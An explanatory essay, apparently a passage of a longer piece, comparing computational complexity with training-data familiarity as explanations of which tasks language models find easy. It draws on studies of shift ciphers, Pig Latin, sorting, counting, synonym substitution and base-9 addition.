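# Training-data familiarity and what makes a task easy for language models

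## Two meanings of an easy task

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies train these models on huge collections of text, much of it from the Internet. People then use them for tasks that don't look like prediction, such as doing arithmetic, decoding ciphers, solving puzzles and checking proofs. Models find some of these tasks easy and others hard, and there are two rival explanations for the difference. One comes from computer science, where a problem is easy if it takes few steps to solve. The other is that a task is easy for a model if its training text contained many similar tasks.

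The two explanations often make the same predictions, because people write more about simple things than about complicated ones. Telling them apart requires cases where their predictions differ, and finding those cases requires stating each explanation fairly precisely.

### Colouring a map

Without the small Capital Territory, mainland Australia has five states and the Northern Territory, with nine borders between them. The task is to paint each region red, green or blue so that no two neighbours share a colour. Mathematicians first turn the map into a network called a graph. As Theorem of the Day, a website of illustrated theorems, explains, each region becomes a point (a vertex) and each shared border becomes a line between two points (an edge).

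Suppose somebody proposes red for South Australia, green for Western Australia, Queensland and Victoria, and blue for the Northern Territory and New South Wales. Checking this means comparing the colours once at each of the nine borders. Finding a valid colouring can take longer. Three colours and six regions allow 3⁶ = 729 colourings, of which only six are valid. A person still finds one immediately, because South Australia touches all the other regions, which must then alternate between the two remaining colours. A larger map may have no region like that. Someone colouring it might find, twenty regions after a choice that looked harmless, that no valid colour is left for the next region, and have to go back and change that choice. A flat map with 60 regions has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible colourings, but at most 174 pairs of neighbours to check.

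Computational complexity describes how the steps or memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, n. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether any given map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ. When the answer is yes, though, a valid colouring serves as a certificate, which is a short piece of evidence that makes the answer quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a certificate.

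P lies inside NP, since an algorithm that solves a problem quickly needs no certificate to confirm the answer. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most specialists expect that no such algorithm exists, but there is no proof. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that for many problems generating a solution is provably harder than checking one, which overstates what has been proved, at least for problems like three-colouring.

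A valid colouring is a short certificate that three colours are enough for a map, but for maps in general nobody knows a short certificate that three are not enough. The argument can be short when the map is small. Nevada's five neighbours form a closed ring around it, and a ring of five cannot alternate between two colours, so the ring needs three colours and Nevada needs a fourth. Confirming that a colouring uses the fewest possible colours is therefore potentially much harder than checking whether any neighbours share a colour.

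### What the theory leaves out

Formal difficulty describes how the best algorithm's work grows with the size of the input, usually on the worst input of each size. It has little to do with how hard any single map is. Any finite collection of maps is trivially easy in the formal sense, because an algorithm can contain a table of the answers.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on colouring 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges. The graphs that are hard for exact solvers have hundreds or thousands of vertices. With 17 vertices and three colours, there are only about 129 million possible colourings, and a laptop can easily check them all. NP-completeness therefore does not explain why a model would fail on graphs this small, much less why GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings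 than at producing them.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, turned this into a general objection. Many researchers had hoped that a model could improve its answers by criticising them, based on the idea that checking is easier than solving. They argued that this idea is about computation, and should be irrelevant to a model to the extent that it is doing approximate retrieval, meaning that it produces something close to its training data. If a model retrieves some answers and works out the rest, computational difficulty would still matter for the ones it works out.

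Difficulty for a model may well be distinct from other kinds of difficulty. *LLM Complexity* (2026) proposes a measure of it and compares the resulting ranking of problems with rankings by running time, memory and length of the required answer. Different models largely agreed on which problems were hard, and their ranking had almost no correlation with people's difficulty ratings. The models share a basic design and probably much of their training text, and either could explain their agreement.

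### When many answers are right

Even in complexity theory, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They define generation as producing any one of the correct answers to a question, and verification as deciding whether a given response is one of them.

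If a task has only one correct answer, generating it is at least as hard as verifying it, because anyone who can generate the answer can check a proposed one by comparing the two. Someone who can only verify answers might have to try exponentially many candidates to find the correct one.

A correct answer becomes easier to find as the number of correct answers grows. If a solver draws candidates at random and checks each until one is correct, the expected number of checks is |S| / |A|, where S is the set of all possible responses and A is the set of correct ones. For the Australian map, that is 729 / 6, or about 122. If a third of all paintings were valid, it would be three. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be just as hard to trace.

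Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for two graphs that are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. Any two graphs with different numbers of edges will do. Judging whether an arbitrary pair is isomorphic is harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, though Chandak and colleagues go too far in calling it NP-hard, which nobody has proved. A request for a program that eventually stops is a clearer example. One line of code satisfies the request, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

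Having many correct answers does not by itself make a task harder to check than to do. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and the last digit shows whether a number is one of them. Checking becomes hard when the boundary between right and wrong answers is irregular, because a checker must judge any answer it is given, including near misses, while a generator can stay well inside the boundary. The generation–verification gap, which is the difference between how well a model verifies answers and how well it produces them on the same material, can therefore be positive or negative even in theory.

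### Familiarity and how to measure it

The other explanation starts from training. A model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next word slightly more probable. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that this training should affect how models perform even on tasks where the correct answer doesn't depend on probability, such as decoding a message that has exactly one correct reading. The paper set aside the later, shorter phase of training in which companies tune a model to follow instructions.

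Familiarity is the amount of text in a model's training data that resembles a given task, input or answer. McCoy and colleagues use three quantities that researchers can estimate separately.

Task frequency, also called task probability, is the chance that a randomly selected sample of text illustrates the task. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is an estimated 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2, because online forums use it to hide spoilers and a shift of 2 has no similar common use. GPT-4 decoded the shift of 13 far more accurately, even though the procedure is the same for both.

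Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question was. The reason to expect an effect comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher only one output fits the input, so the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer and the second should never matter. But a trained network rarely estimates anything as exactly zero. As an invented example, suppose the correct decoding is an odd sentence and some wrong decoding is an ordinary one, twenty times as probable as text. If the model puts the first factor at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.1 for the wrong one, the relative scores are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the wrong sentence scores more than twice as high. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem a model has to solve has this form, not that the model carries out this calculation.

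Input probability is how likely the text given to the model is. A model has had more training on common strings. For example, its training data is more likely to include the enciphered form of "time" than that of "emit". McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to have a weaker effect than output probability, because rare inputs hurt performance only when the task depends on experience with those particular inputs, whereas a model favours probable outputs whenever it is uncertain.

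The Australian map scores high on all three. Map colouring is a common exercise, this map is a stock example in artificial intelligence courses, and its solution often appears beside it. Renaming the regions as vertices 0 to 5 and listing the borders in a random order leaves the graph unchanged, and nine comparisons are still enough to check a colouring, but the problem is much less likely to have appeared in that form in a model's training data.

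The difference between content familiarity and format familiarity also matters when comparing solving with checking. Content familiarity is familiarity with the subject matter, rules or answer involved, while format familiarity is familiarity with the kind of request, such as "solve this" or "is this solution correct?". Training can increase one without the other. Davidson and colleagues trained models on statements of invented facts, for instance that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They then tested the models with questions that asked either for the cure or whether a named cure was correct. The training contained neither kind of question, so it made the models more familiar with the content but gave them no practice with either format beyond whatever they had from their original training.

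Measuring any of this for a commercial model is awkward, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. McCoy and colleagues turned to C4, a public collection of web text, and counted phrases that people use when they mention a task, since texts seldom label the task itself. Such counts rest on three assumptions:

- The public collection resembles the secret one.
- The phrases find a representative share of the relevant passages.
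- People illustrate a task about as often, relative to others, as they mention it.

Counting mentions of a task can give a misleading estimate of how common it is, because ROT2 is also the name of a gene and people often put numbers in ascending order without saying so. Searching directly for enciphered words worked no better. For example, "stop" shifted back by one letter becomes "rsno", which is also the abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The counts also don't match GPT-4's performance, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4 but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents. Davidson and colleagues point out that disclosing training data would help only so much, because released datasets are so large that a model's exposure to any one fact is nearly impossible to estimate.

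I would trust these counts for a difference of sixty to one and much less for a difference of two to one.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, gave the boldest version of the familiarity explanation in a keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle in August 2024. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the talk, and the podcast site Metacast has a transcript. In it, he offers the hypothesis that performance "depends purely on task familiarity and not at all on task complexity". If so, models could do a task of any complexity, provided the training text covered it. His example was the shift cipher, which he said models could solve for shifts such as 3 and 5 but not for 13. McCoy and colleagues had already found the opposite for GPT-4 with a shift of 13. Chollet's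 error doesn't refute his hypothesis, because 13 is in fact a familiar shift, but it shows that guesses about familiarity can be unreliable without a count of how often the task appears in training text.

McCoy and colleagues make the weak claim that when two tasks are equally complex, models do better on the more frequent one. This allows complexity to matter too, perhaps more than familiarity does, and it does not imply that a model is incapable of the rare task.

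Set beside a pure complexity account, in which only the computational cost of a task counts, the two claims give these predictions:

| Comparison | Strong claim | Weak claim | Complexity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare versions of one task, equal complexity | Better on the common version | Better on the common version | No difference |
| Small and large instances, equally familiar | No difference | No prediction | Better on the small instance |
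| A rare simple task and a common complex one | Better on the common task | No prediction | Better on the simple task |
| Solving and checking, where checking is much cheaper | Better at whichever is more familiar, in content and format | No prediction | Better at checking |
| Solving and checking, at similar cost | Better at whichever is more familiar | Better at whichever is more familiar | No difference |

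The first row is the easiest to test. A difference there counts against the complexity account but is consistent with both familiarity claims. Separating the strong claim from the weak one requires the second or third row. The second row is hard to test because large instances tend to be rare as well. For example, the web contains many more products of two-digit numbers than of ten-digit ones, so a model that fails at long multiplication could be failing because the problems are large or because they are rare.

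An experiment can also avoid counting by using material that nobody has written before. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) used artificial languages drawn at random from a large set with very simple grammars. Language models asked to predict the next symbol did worse than n-gram models, older predictors that only tally which symbols tend to follow the last few. So low complexity does not guarantee success on unfamiliar material. But the strong claim requires that complexity be irrelevant, which this experiment cannot show because it deliberately kept complexity low.

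If training data contains more requests to solve than to check, the strong claim implies that a model may be worse at checking a colouring than at finding one, even though checking takes one pass over the borders. If requests to check are more common, the strong claim and the complexity account both predict that checking is easier, so good performance at checking can't show which is right.

Researchers should estimate a task's familiarity from something other than the model's accuracy, and do so before looking at the score. Otherwise, they may take success on a supposedly rare task as evidence that it was in the training text after all, and failure as evidence that it was not. Stechly and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, criticise a similar habit among defenders of the models, who attribute failures to missing training and successes to generalisation. Either kind of reasoning can explain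 any result.

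## Ciphers, Pig Latin and sorting: common and rare tasks of equal complexity

If familiarity matters in its own right, a model should do better on a common task than on a rare one that takes the same steps. McCoy and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used eleven tasks, most of which a person could do with pencil and paper, such as decoding ciphers, reversing the words of a sentence, counting letters and sorting lists. A typical condition had 100 examples. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the peer-reviewed version, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

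Nearly all the prompts asked for the answer without intermediate reasoning. More elaborate prompts would probably have raised the scores, but testing the weak claim requires only that both versions of a task use the same kind of prompt and that the model make some mistakes.

Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. McCoy and colleagues therefore checked whether both models knew the letters inside a token by asking them to spell 1,000 single-token words. Both spelled more than 99% of them correctly, so ignorance of spelling does not explain the failures on letter puzzles that follow.

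### One sentence, two shifts

Shifting each letter of "Well, if they don't come, so be it." forward by 2 places gives "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv." W becomes Y and e becomes g. The count returns to a after z, so the y in "they" becomes a. A shift of 13 gives "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg." To decode either one, a person counts back the same number of places.

The prompt named the shift and included one sentence with its enciphered form. GPT-4 decoded the text with a shift of 13 perfectly. For the text with a shift of 2, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it," which keeps the punctuation and the rough word lengths but loses the meaning. The results over 100 sentences of ordinary English were as follows.

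| Shift | Frequency in C4 | GPT-4's decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Among the three most common | 0.82 |
| 3 | Among the three most common | 0.76 |
| 13 | The most common | About 0.50 |
| 2 | About a sixtieth of the figure for 13 | 0.02 |
| 12 | Less than a hundredth of the figure for 13 | Below 0.03 |

GPT-4 scored below 0.03 on all 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining how shift ciphers work, and a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.21 on the shift of 13 and zero on every other shift.

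Differences in complexity do not easily explain this pattern. Every shift requires counting along the alphabet, and if longer counts were harder, accuracy on a shift of 2 should fall between that on shifts of 1 and 3. A shift of 13 does have one advantage. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or backward leads to the same letter, and a model cannot fail by going in the wrong direction. But GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3, which lack this advantage.

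A single wrong letter made the whole sentence count as wrong. Such strict scoring can turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in score, but here the difference in skill was also large. The sentences averaged 99 characters, and GPT-4's answers needed an average of 3.4 single-character changes (the edit distance) to match the correct sentence for a shift of 13, and 68.4 for a shift of 10.

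### Pig Latin and an invented twin

Pig Latin is a code that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay", so "long" becomes "onglay". McCoy and colleagues invented a variant called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead, giving "ongluv". GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of English sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

Strict scoring probably exaggerates this gap. If a model converts each word correctly 94% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get about 40% of 15-word sentences entirely right. At 87% per word, it will get about 12% right. The difference between Pig Latin and its rare counterpart could therefore be as small as seven percentage points per word.

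Nobody had written Boar Etruscan before, so comparing it with Pig Latin contrasts a new code with a familiar one. Pig Latin also has variants that are themselves more or less familiar. They differ only in the ending they give to words that begin with a vowel, so "in" may become "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". In the Pile, a public collection of text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 cases of "way", 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". GPT-4's accuracy in converting English into these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. The size of this effect is surprising because most words in a sentence are identical across the four variants.

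In the other direction, from Pig Latin to English, accuracy varied little between variants, and the differences were not statistically significant. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. A reader who has never seen the "hay" variant can still guess that "inhay" means "in". If this explanation is right, the rarity of a task matters mainly when the model has to write the unusual part.

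### Acronyms, temperatures and sorted lists

People often form acronyms from the first letters of words but rarely from the second letters. McCoy and colleagues used the same answers for both versions of the task. For example, the first letters of "revolve edifice scrappy panicky outlast negated drizzle" spell RESPOND, as do the second letters of "prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice". GPT-4 got 76% of the first-letter acronyms right and 3% of the second-letter ones. The two versions are less evenly matched than the ciphers, because finding the second letter arguably takes one more step. Each word also consisted of two tokens, so the spelling test on single-token words does not fully apply here.

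The two arithmetic tasks are more closely matched. Multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and examples are common on the web. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no particular use. GPT-4 got 33% right with the temperature formula and none with the other. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs so that both formulas gave the same answers, the scores were 44% and zero, so the familiarity of the answers can't explain the gap.

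GPT-4 might have memorised pairs of temperatures and done no arithmetic. To make that less likely, McCoy and colleagues also tested inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of C4. Both models did better on these inputs when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, even though it already contained the formula. An uninformative sentence about returning an answer based on an input also helped, though less, so part of the improvement had nothing to do with temperature. Mentioning Celsius may have triggered a general procedure that the model applies only in that setting, or it may have helped the model recall rare memorised pairs. Nobody can rule out the second explanation without OpenAI's training data.

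The phrase "in alphabetical order" appears over 95,000 times in C4, about 150 times as often as "in reverse alphabetical order", which appears 629 times. Sorting numbers is a useful control because its two directions are much closer in frequency, with "in descending order" about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order".

| Sorting task | Phrase count in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
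|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | Over 95,000 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

If sorting backwards were generally harder, descending numbers should have been harder to sort than ascending ones, but the differences were not significant in either model. This control is good but imperfect, because alphabetical order depends on a sequence that people nearly always recite forwards, whereas comparing two numbers works the same way whichever comes first in the list. GPT-4's difficulty with reverse alphabetical order could therefore come from how it learned the alphabet. That would still be an effect of familiarity, but with the alphabet's usual order rather than with the task of sorting.

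The way a problem is written can affect accuracy even when the calculation stays the same. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating lowercase and capital letters, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Only the drop for alternating letters was statistically significant. McCoy and colleagues note that, at about the same time, Wu and colleagues found similar losses on counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of its default assumptions.

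### How a likely wrong sentence can win

The argument from Bayes' rule also shows how well a model must know a task to resist a probable wrong answer. Dividing the rule for a wrong answer, w, by the rule for the right one, r, gives the odds between them:

P(w | input) / P(r | input) = [P(input | w) / P(input | r)] × [P(w) / P(r)]

The wrong answer wins if the product on the right is greater than one, and a large enough second bracket can make it so unless the first bracket is zero.

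One of McCoy and colleagues' test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy", while the much more likely "own" would become "bja". Suppose, with invented figures, that "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" in that position. Suppose also that the model has learned the cipher well and gives the final y a probability of 0.999 if the original letter was l and 0.0005 if it was n. The cipher evidence then favours "owl" by about 2,000 to one, but the sentence context favours "own" by 10,000 to one, so "own" is still about five times as probable overall. If the model instead gave the y a probability of one in a million when the original letter was n, "owl" would be about 100 times as probable as "own".

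GPT-4 answered "own". McCoy and colleagues had changed one word in each of 100 ordinary sentences to test for this kind of error, and both models gave the likelier but wrong word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 also turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". These errors are stronger evidence than a low score alone, because the hypothesis predicted which mistake the model would make. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make similar corrections, which are useful when the odd word is a typo.

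The formula also suggests that when a model barely knows a cipher, the input hardly distinguishes one candidate from another, so the output depends mostly on which text is probable. For a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced a motivational saying often attributed to Aristotle, a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox, and the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy, none of which were related to the message. Some errors don't fit this account. For a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", even though "decision" is the more common word. McCoy and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the influence of the prompt, which discussed ciphers.

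To measure the effect more broadly, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from recent news articles and made two less probable versions of each. In one, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" In the other, they shuffled all the words of the altered sentence except the first and last. Enciphered text looks like gibberish regardless of its meaning, so the cipher inputs stayed about equally improbable while the outputs varied in probability. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at the two extremes.

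| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Restoring the order of reversed words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming first-letter acronyms | 76% | 67% |

The acronym task used common and rare words as answers instead of sentences, and the effect was modest. In article swapping, the inputs became less probable along with the outputs, so the fall in performance doesn't by itself show that the outputs were responsible. Further tests suggested that the outputs were the main cause.

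### Counting to 29 and counting to 30

Counting tasks can test whether a number's size or its frequency in text has more effect on a model's accuracy. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly 97% of the time and 29 letters only 17% of the time. Counting to 30 takes one more step, but people write the number 30 more often than 29.

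McCoy and colleagues tested lists of every length from 1 to 100 and ranked the lengths by accuracy. For GPT-4 on lists of characters, the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with how often each number appears in C4 and 0.76 with the size of the number. On lists of words, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70. Common numbers also tend to be small, so they compared numbers at least twice as frequent as a near neighbour with those rarer neighbours, keeping the average size of the two groups the same. Both models still did much better on the common numbers.

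In an analysis that included both factors, a number's size still had a separate effect on counting characters for both models, but no significant effect on counting words. This is some evidence against Chollet's strong claim that complexity plays no part, but it isn't decisive. Counts from C4 are an imperfect measure of how familiar a number was to GPT-4, so the effect of size could reflect familiarity that those counts missed.

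### Why the input matters less

A rare input is harder for a model only because the model has had little practice with that string, but when the correct output is rare, the model may also favor more probable alternatives. A shift of 13 is an unusually clean test of this difference. Shifting by 13 twice restores the original letter, so encoding and decoding are the same function and equally complex. Decoding turns gibberish into English, while encoding does the reverse. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% at decoding and 21% at encoding. Reversing the order of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was normal English and 86% when it was reversed English. In both tasks, improbable outputs reduced accuracy more than improbable inputs did.

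Varying the probability of the input while holding that of the output roughly constant produced mixed results. When encoding with a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 21% on ordinary sentences and 11% on shuffled ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In counting, the effects were mostly tiny and sometimes the opposite of what was expected.

How common the input is matters for birthdays, because no procedure turns a name into a date of birth and a model can answer only if it has learned the fact. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures in the test, and for 23% of the least mentioned. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models may handle some procedural tasks partly in the same way, by remembering the enciphered forms of particular words instead of applying the cipher. Their results on encoding are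 consistent with this but do not prove it. They also cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that models did better at arithmetic when the numbers in the question were common in the training text.

### Weak points in the frequency explanation

McCoy and colleagues tested seven pairs of common and rare tasks, counting encoding and decoding separately for the shift cipher and for Pig Latin. Models did better on the common version in every pair. C4 counts correctly predict which three shifts GPT-4 could decode, but not how its performance ranked among them.

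The counting method may be partly responsible, because it included documents that mentioned a shift but contained no enciphered text. Documents about shifts of 1 and 3 often explain how ciphers work, while a shift of 13 appears mostly on forums, where people use it without explaining it. One clear explanation might teach a model more than many unexplained messages. If so, counting documents is too crude, and a better measure would account for what each document contains. This is speculation, but it could be tested by training models on controlled mixtures of text.

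The Pig Latin counts are also small, with 148 usable cases in The Pile and only 75 in C4. "Way" is more common than "ay" in both collections, but in a 2003 survey of speakers many more people used "ay". GPT-4's scores follow the order in the written collections, as expected of a model that learned from text, though the difference from the survey shows how much a frequency estimate can depend on its source.

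Better prompting can shrink the effect but does not eliminate it. McCoy and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Decoding improved substantially but still peaked at shifts of 1, 3 and 13. The difference between GPT-4's performance on shifts of 13 and 2 was no longer statistically significant, but it still did better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12. This is roughly what one would expect if breaking a rare task into common steps, such as moving a single letter, makes it easier. The prompts appeared to make encoding worse. The same group later repeated some of the tests on o1, a reasoning-trained model from OpenAI.

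GPT-4 rated problems as easy even when it had answered them wrongly. McCoy and colleagues gave it fifteen problems that it got wrong, five each in counting, article swapping and decoding a cipher with a shift of 10, and asked it how hard each had been on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated them all 1. After miscounting a list of 29 letters, it wrote that counting characters was straightforward for a computer program, which is true but did not describe its own performance.

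### Counting phrases in the actual training text

In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) studied four smaller models whose developers have published the training text, so they didn't need a substitute collection. Two were OLMo models, trained on the Dolma collection, and two were Pythia models, trained on the Pile. The models had one to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

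Ruzzetti and colleagues measured the familiarity of each test question by splitting it into overlapping sequences of seven tokens and counting how often each sequence occurs in the model's training text. They scored each sequence from 1 to 10 according to where its count fell among all the counts for that test, then averaged these scores to get the question's popularity. For questions with two possible answers, they used the difference in popularity between the right answer and the wrong one, divided by the popularity of the right one.

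Models generally did better on questions above the median popularity than on those below it, with a difference of up to 20% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The difference was small on tests of grammar and almost zero on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

On the two-option tests, a model's answer was the option whose text it assigned the higher probability. Popular wording can raise that probability directly, so part of the effect comes from the scoring method. Popular questions may also be easier for other reasons, such as describing simpler situations.

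To deal with the second problem, Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. The questions kept roughly the same meaning but became less familiar, because the synonyms were usually rarer in the training text. The tests included PIQA, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and COPA, in which it chooses which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another. On these three tests, the models lost between 16% and 28% of their original accuracy. On the grammar tests, they lost between 7% and 16%. The larger Pythia model's accuracy on COPA fell from 80% to 58%, where guessing would give about 50%.

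Synonyms are rarely perfect substitutes, and some of this loss may come from sentences that became awkward or changed their meaning. Ruzzetti and colleagues asked another language model to compare 50 original and altered sentences from each test, and it judged that 95% had the same meaning. That is reassuring, but the test is of whether language models handle synonyms properly, so people's scores on the altered questions would be a better standard than a language model's judgment. The questions that models got wrong only in their altered form had become less popular, but so had most of the others. It would be more informative to know whether these questions had lost more popularity than the ones that models still answered correctly.

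A model can apparently benefit from the frequent appearance of similar phrases in its training data without having memorised the test. Ruzzetti and colleagues checked whether a model could complete the second half of a question from the first, and whether it assigned the original wording a suspiciously higher probability than slightly altered versions. Neither measure predicted which questions the model would answer correctly any better than assuming that it would always be right. Larger models were not reliably less affected by the change of wording, and on PIQA, LAMBADA and COPA the larger Pythia model lost a greater share of its accuracy than the smaller one.

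## Counterfactual tasks: base-9 addition, one-based Python and altered chess

Researchers can make a counterfactual task by changing one of a task's rules, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. This changes the task itself, whereas replacing a word with a rarer synonym changes only how the question reads. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks. Each had a default version, such as addition in base 10, and at least one counterfactual version, such as addition in base 9. The other ten tasks were predicting what a program prints, writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, judging logical arguments, placing objects in a room, drawing pictures with code, fingering guitar and ukulele chords, recalling the notes of melodies, judging chess openings and playing the card game SET.

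Wu and colleagues tested four models, all now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. On most tasks, they prompted the models both with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step", which gets a model to write a chain of thought.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w. The default conditions are the ones most text assumes. If the default and altered versions are equally hard, a model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well on both, while a model whose skill is tied to the default conditions should do worse on the altered version. The altered conditions don't have to be new to the model. Mathematicians have written about base 9, but far less text uses it than base 10.

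### One sum in two bases

To add 75 and 48 in base 10, a person starts with 5 + 8 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 = 12, so the answer is 123.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 75 and 48 in base 9, a person first adds five and eight to get thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so they write 4 and carry 1. Seven, four and the carried one make twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 134. Converting to base 10 confirms this. 75 becomes 7 × 9 + 5 = 68 and 48 becomes 4 × 9 + 8 = 44, which add up to 112, and 134 becomes 81 + 27 + 4 = 112. Adding 75 and 48 takes two column sums and two carries in either base, and the only difference is whether a column carries at nine or at ten.

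A model could fail at base-9 addition because it ignored or misunderstood the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the altered rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18.

In the check of whether models understood base 9, half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the highest digit, which require a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, which don't. A model that ignored the instruction about base 9 could score 50% by getting the second half right. PaLM-2 scored 53.5% and Claude 47.5%, so they may have failed at base-9 addition because they hadn't understood the rule. GPT-4 scored 90%, but if all its mistakes were on the carry questions, it got a fifth of those wrong.

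The models then added 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in each base. Wu and colleagues chose sums whose answers would be wrong in base 10. The table shows the percentage that each model got right without step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
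| Claude | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

### Common conditions and nearby conditions

Performance falls sharply from base 10 to the other bases, but the differences among the other bases are more informative. All four models did better in both base 8 and base 16 than in either base 9 or base 11, even though 9 and 11 are the closest to 10. Distance from base 10 therefore can't explain the results on its own. Programmers regularly use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone has a use for 9 or 11.

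Complexity does not explain this order either. There are 81 possible sums of two single digits in base 9 and 256 in base 16, so base 16 should be harder. Wu and colleagues also chose the four bases in advance to compare common with uncommon ones, so they did not infer familiarity from the scores. They did not count how often each base appears in text, though the difference is probably large. The order had one exception with step-by-step prompting, where Claude scored 4.0% in base 11 and 1.4% in base 8, but both scores are close to zero.

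The guitar task offers a similar comparison. Guitarists often lower the bottom string from E to D, a tuning called drop D. Raising it to F is a smaller change in pitch, but few people do it. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 gave correct fingerings for 47.5% of chords in standard tuning, 22.5% in drop D and 11.7% with the string at F. The other three models got no more than 5% right in either altered tuning, too few to compare.

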